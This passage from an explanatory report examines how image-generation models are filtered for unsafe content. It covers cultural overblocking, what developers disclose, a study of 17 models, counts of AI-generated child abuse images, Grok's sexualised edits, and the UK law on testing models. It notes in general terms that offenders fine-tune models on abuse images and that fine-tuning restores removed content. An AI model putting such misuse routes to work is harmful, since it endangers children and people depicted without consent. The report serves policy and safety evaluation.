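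Filters can also censor minority culture unintentionally. CuRSE-Bench includes pictures of Latin American folk saints such as Santa Muerte under crime-related harms because criminals have adopted these saints. Most of the evidence for these labels came from news and legal sources, but the saints also have many law-abiding followers. A filter built on the labels would treat a devotional picture as a sign of crime. The researchers call the labels provisional and plan to consult religious studies.

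Existing filters block some legitimate subjects. When Rege and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 for pictures of their 300 cultural subjects, its safety filters blocked 17 per cent of the images. Two-thirds of the requests for famous people failed, probably because of rules about real individuals. More than a fifth of the requests for artworks (busts, frescoes, oil paintings, pottery and statues) also failed.

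Removing images of a culture can itself cause offence, because a model with little information about a culture tends to produce stereotypes. Vasilev and colleagues argue that avoiding culture-specific features may be riskier than including them. Correcting the output without regard to context can also cause problems. Kiden and colleagues recall that Google's effort to make Gemini show diverse people led it to generate racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

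Easy recovery can be a benefit when cultures disagree about whether the removed content is unsafe. If a developer filtered out folk saints, users of a closed-weight service would have to accept the decision unless the developer offered fine-tuning. A community using an open-weight model could probably restore its saints by fine-tuning the model on a few dozen pictures, as researchers have done with painters' styles.

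## What released models and misuse reports show

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that researchers trained, edited or attacked themselves. Outsiders have much less evidence about the models that millions of people use. They have only what developers say about their data, tests of the finished products, and counts of abusive images found online.

### What developers say they filter

In 2022 OpenAI published one of the earliest and fullest accounts of filtering training data. It trained classifiers to find sexual and violent images, then removed the images they flagged from DALL-E 2's training data. OpenAI preferred losing some good images to keeping bad ones, because teaching a model something later is much easier than making it forget. The filter removed a larger share of the images captioned "woman" than of those captioned "man", so OpenAI weighted the remaining images differently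 in training to correct the imbalance. Some of the extra removals were probably right, since web images of women are more often sexual, so the imbalance is not a reliable measure of how many images the filter removed by mistake.

Stability AI published its filtering cut-offs. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, it dropped every image that LAION's classifier scored above 0.1. For version 2.1, it loosened the cut-off to 0.98, which excludes only images the classifier scores as almost certainly unsafe. Version 2.0 produced about half as much nudity as version 1.4 in the test by Gandikota and colleagues, but it also had a new text encoder, so the filter may not account for the whole reduction.

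NSFW filtering is still common, as the 2026 reports on Lens and the Chinese model HiDream-O1-Image show. A developer's statement that it removed NSFW images omits most of what an outsider needs to judge the filter, such as the policy behind the classifier and the share of unsafe images it missed. NSFW usually refers to sex and nudity, so the statement may not cover hate or self-harm.

The checks around a model can be just as obscure. El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGuard*, knew of no public documentation of how Midjourney and DALL-E filter what users ask for and receive. Open software isn't always clearer. The safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion compares each picture with 17 unwanted concepts, but its developers published only the numbers that represent the concepts, without their names. Other researchers worked out that all 17 relate to nudity. That helps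 to explain why this checker flagged far fewer pictures than LlavaGuard did in the controlled experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, who call for more openness about safety measures and point to OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX, as examples. (Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs.)

### Promises about child safety

The child-safety commitments organised by Thorn and All Tech Is Human ask companies to keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content, avoid sources of training data likely to contain CSAM, and remove and report any CSAM they find.

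A company can keep pictures of children and sexual pictures out of the same training set by removing either kind, but either choice can make the model worse at drawing harmless subjects, such as playgrounds or bodies.

The commitments are voluntary. Because of the secrecy that Creţu complains about, an outsider often can't tell a company with a careful filter from one that searches captions for a few keywords, even though the careful filter could easily find several times as many pictures of children.

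### Seventeen models in three years

Testing the finished models avoids relying on developers' statements. Friedrich and colleagues gave their test prompts to 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and used LlavaGuard to label the pictures. The share of unsafe outputs rose by about 6 percentage points a year.

The rank correlation between release date and unsafe-output rate was 0.58, where 1 would mean that each model was less safe than every earlier one. Chance would produce a correlation this strong only about 1.5 per cent of the time. That calculation treats the models as independent, but models from the same developer often share data and methods, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than it looks.

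The trend has several possible explanations. One is that developers may have filtered their data less thoroughly. But a rise of 6 points a year adds up to roughly 20 points over the whole period, while raising contamination from 0 to 9.6 per cent in the controlled experiment added only 10 points. If the experiment's results apply to released models, worse filtering is unlikely to account for the whole rise.

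Newer models also produce better images. In the same experiment, fine-tuning on attractive, entirely safe pictures raised the unsafe-output rate of the models trained on the large datasets by 4 to 9 points, about as much as the trend adds in a year. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that gains in capability and realism alone could raise the measured rates.

Better prompt-following could have a similar effect. An older model given a long description of a violent scene may leave out the violence because it misses part of the prompt or because its text encoder cuts the prompt off at 77 tokens. Most of the test prompts are adversarial, so a model that follows them accurately will score worse than one that doesn't. When the researchers replaced CLIP with the newer T5-Gemma in their own model, the rate rose by about 2 points.

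All these things changed together between 2022 and 2026, and developers disclosed few of the details, so a comparison of release dates can't separate their effects. A developer could have improved its filter every year and still have moved up the graph because its models improved faster than the filter did.

The differences between categories are a better clue to the cause. Hate and self-harm rose most steeply, while nudity stayed flat. If better drawing ability were the only cause, nudity should have risen too. Friedrich and colleagues think the pattern fits developers filtering NSFW content and paying less attention to other categories. That also matches what developers say they do. This is some of the best evidence from released models that filtering has an effect, but it is indirect. Older models could already draw nudity well, so nudity may have had less room to rise.

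### Counts of AI-generated abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove child abuse images online, publishes the most widely quoted figures on misuse. It assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than the 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a slightly higher 2025 total of 4,586, which would make the rise 38 per cent.

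These figures cover only still images, which were low in 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) counts 8,029 images and videos in 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024. The 2024 total was therefore about 7,040, of which only 13 were videos.

| Period | Still images | Still images per month | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,030 | about 590 | 13 |
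| 2025 | 4,586 | 382 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | 1,052 | not in this count |

The monthly number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, while videos rose from almost none to thousands. In the first half of 2026, the monthly number of still images was 2.75 times that of 2025 and 1.8 times that of 2024. Both increases are large, but the comparison with 2024 is the better guide to the longer trend.

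The main count includes only images realistic enough to pass for photographs, because British law treats them as photographs. Cartoons and other obviously artificial pictures are listed separately. Analysts decide whether AI made an image by looking for obvious mistakes and considering what victims tell them, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). This is getting harder. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that AI images used to look polished, but some now resemble grainy, badly lit snapshots. Analysts may therefore record some of the most convincing AI images as real photographs.

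The count also depends on what people report and where analysts look. One person can generate a large set of pictures of the same child, so a single discovery may add many images to the total. AI-generated images made up about 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded in 2025.

None of this measures how well filtering works. The totals don't show which model made each picture, how its developer prepared the training data, or how many attempts failed. If a filter stopped nine out of ten people who tried to make such images, the count would include only the tenth person's images, and the filter might look useless.

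The figures confirm that people misuse image models on a significant scale, and other evidence indicates how some of them do it. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) describes offenders who fine-tune existing models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page with links to models of this kind depicting 128 named victims. Fine-tuning was also the easiest way to bring back removed content in the experiments on filtering and editing. The factsheet doesn't show whether the offenders started with filtered models, or whether a filter slowed them down.

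### Three million images from Grok

The largest misuse figure is for a closed-weight service. In late December 2025, the social network X let users edit any posted picture with one click using Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's xAI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

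The organisation took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in that time. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, and

4.6 million × 12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 3.0 million

With a sample this large, random error is only about 30,000 images either way, but errors by the AI tool matter more. Its F1 score, which combines missed images and false alarms, was 95 per cent. The true total would be about 2.7 million if all its mistakes were false alarms, and about 3.3 million if they were all misses.

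The estimate for children is less precise because it comes from only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. However, people checked that each of the 101 images clearly showed someone under 18.

The definition of "sexualised" includes any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as explicit poses and situations. Many of the 3 million images would therefore be lawful if the person had agreed to them. The researchers did not collect the prompts or the original pictures, so they can't tell how many people had agreed, how many of the originals were already sexualised, or which images were edited photographs and which Grok made from text alone.

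A model can edit a photograph of a real person to show them in a bikini without having been trained on pictures of that person or on pornography. The photograph supplies the face and pose, and the model adds skin and swimwear, which it can learn from holiday pictures and clothing shops' photos. A filter that removed every nude from the training data would leave this ability largely intact. Filtering might do more to prevent explicit results, but the estimate doesn't report those separately, which makes it harder to judge what filtering could have prevented.

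Checks on requests and finished pictures are better suited to this problem, and xAI controls both. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026, and further restrictions on undressing people followed on 14 January. Such quick changes probably involved the service around the model more than its training data. The study covers only the period up to 8 January, so it can't show how well the restrictions worked.

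Fake sexual pictures of real people are a problem well beyond X. The British service Report Remove lets people under 18 report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of pictures that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software.

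### The lawsuit over Grok's training data

A lawsuit filed on 26 August 2026 alleges that xAI trained Grok on CSAM. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) describes it as apparently the first publicly reported case to make that allegation. The plaintiff, a survivor of childhood abuse who wants to represent other victims too, alleges that the training data included images of her abuse and that Grok later generated new explicit images with her likeness.

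These are allegations, and Tech Times UK reported no ruling when it covered the case about a week after it began. Even if Grok generated pictures of the plaintiff, this would not prove that xAI had trained it on images of her, because a user could have uploaded one. Comparing the training data with lists of known abuse images, as LAION did with its dataset, would provide better evidence, and the court might order xAI to disclose the results.

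The complaint also argues that abusive pictures from one version of Grok could end up in the training data of the next, because xAI's terms allow the company to train on public posts and on Grok's own pictures by default. Matching against known images would miss most of these pictures, because each one is new.

xAI has taken action against users as well. In a separate lawsuit against people it accuses of using Grok to make CSAM, the company said that it had sent more than 73,000 reports to the US clearing house NCMEC in 2026, and that these had led to at least 244 arrests. A large number of reports can mean a great deal of abuse, thorough detection, or both.

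### Testing a model for CSAM

The most direct way to test whether a model can produce CSAM is to try, but a successful test creates an illegal image. Researchers have therefore had to use harmless stand-ins, and developers face the same obstacle. Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that British companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they run such tests. As a result, they can't properly check whether their safeguards work.

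The letter proposed a solution, which Parliament passed on 29 April 2026 as part of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Act lets a minister authorise particular people or organisations to test AI systems. Regulations can then give them a defence if the testing would otherwise break the law on CSAM, extreme pornography or intimate images shared without consent. DIGIT reported that the government wanted child-safety charities and technology companies to test models before release.

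An authorised tester could replace the stand-ins with direct measurements. For example, it could count how many attempts it takes to get illegal content from a filtered model, then repeat the test after fine-tuning. But the Act does not itself authorise any testers, because the defence depends on regulations and on whom the minister chooses.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" intended for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Other sections do the same for Scotland and Northern Ireland. A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service, so the offence would cover a set of fine-tuned weights. The offence did not come into force when the Act became law in April, although by October Pandey was describing adapting models for this purpose as already illegal.

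The UK government says the offence targets people who optimise models to make CSAM and will not criminalise AI developers. The law therefore punishes someone who deliberately restores or adds this ability, but doesn't require the original developer to have removed it. This division makes sense for open-weight models, since experiments suggest that no filter or edit yet reliably withstands deliberate fine-tuning, but it does little to encourage developers to filter well.

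The offence could also apply to researchers. Someone who fine-tuned a filtered model on abuse images to see how quickly it learned would be making a model the Act bans. People who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime have a defence to this offence, but not to the separate crime of making the images. Such a study would probably need the minister's authorisation.

The Internet Watch Foundation points out that no British law requires companies to test their models before release or to share the results. An authorised charity could download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's help. It could test a closed-weight model through the public service, but it would need the developer's cooperation to find out what the model can do without the service's checks.
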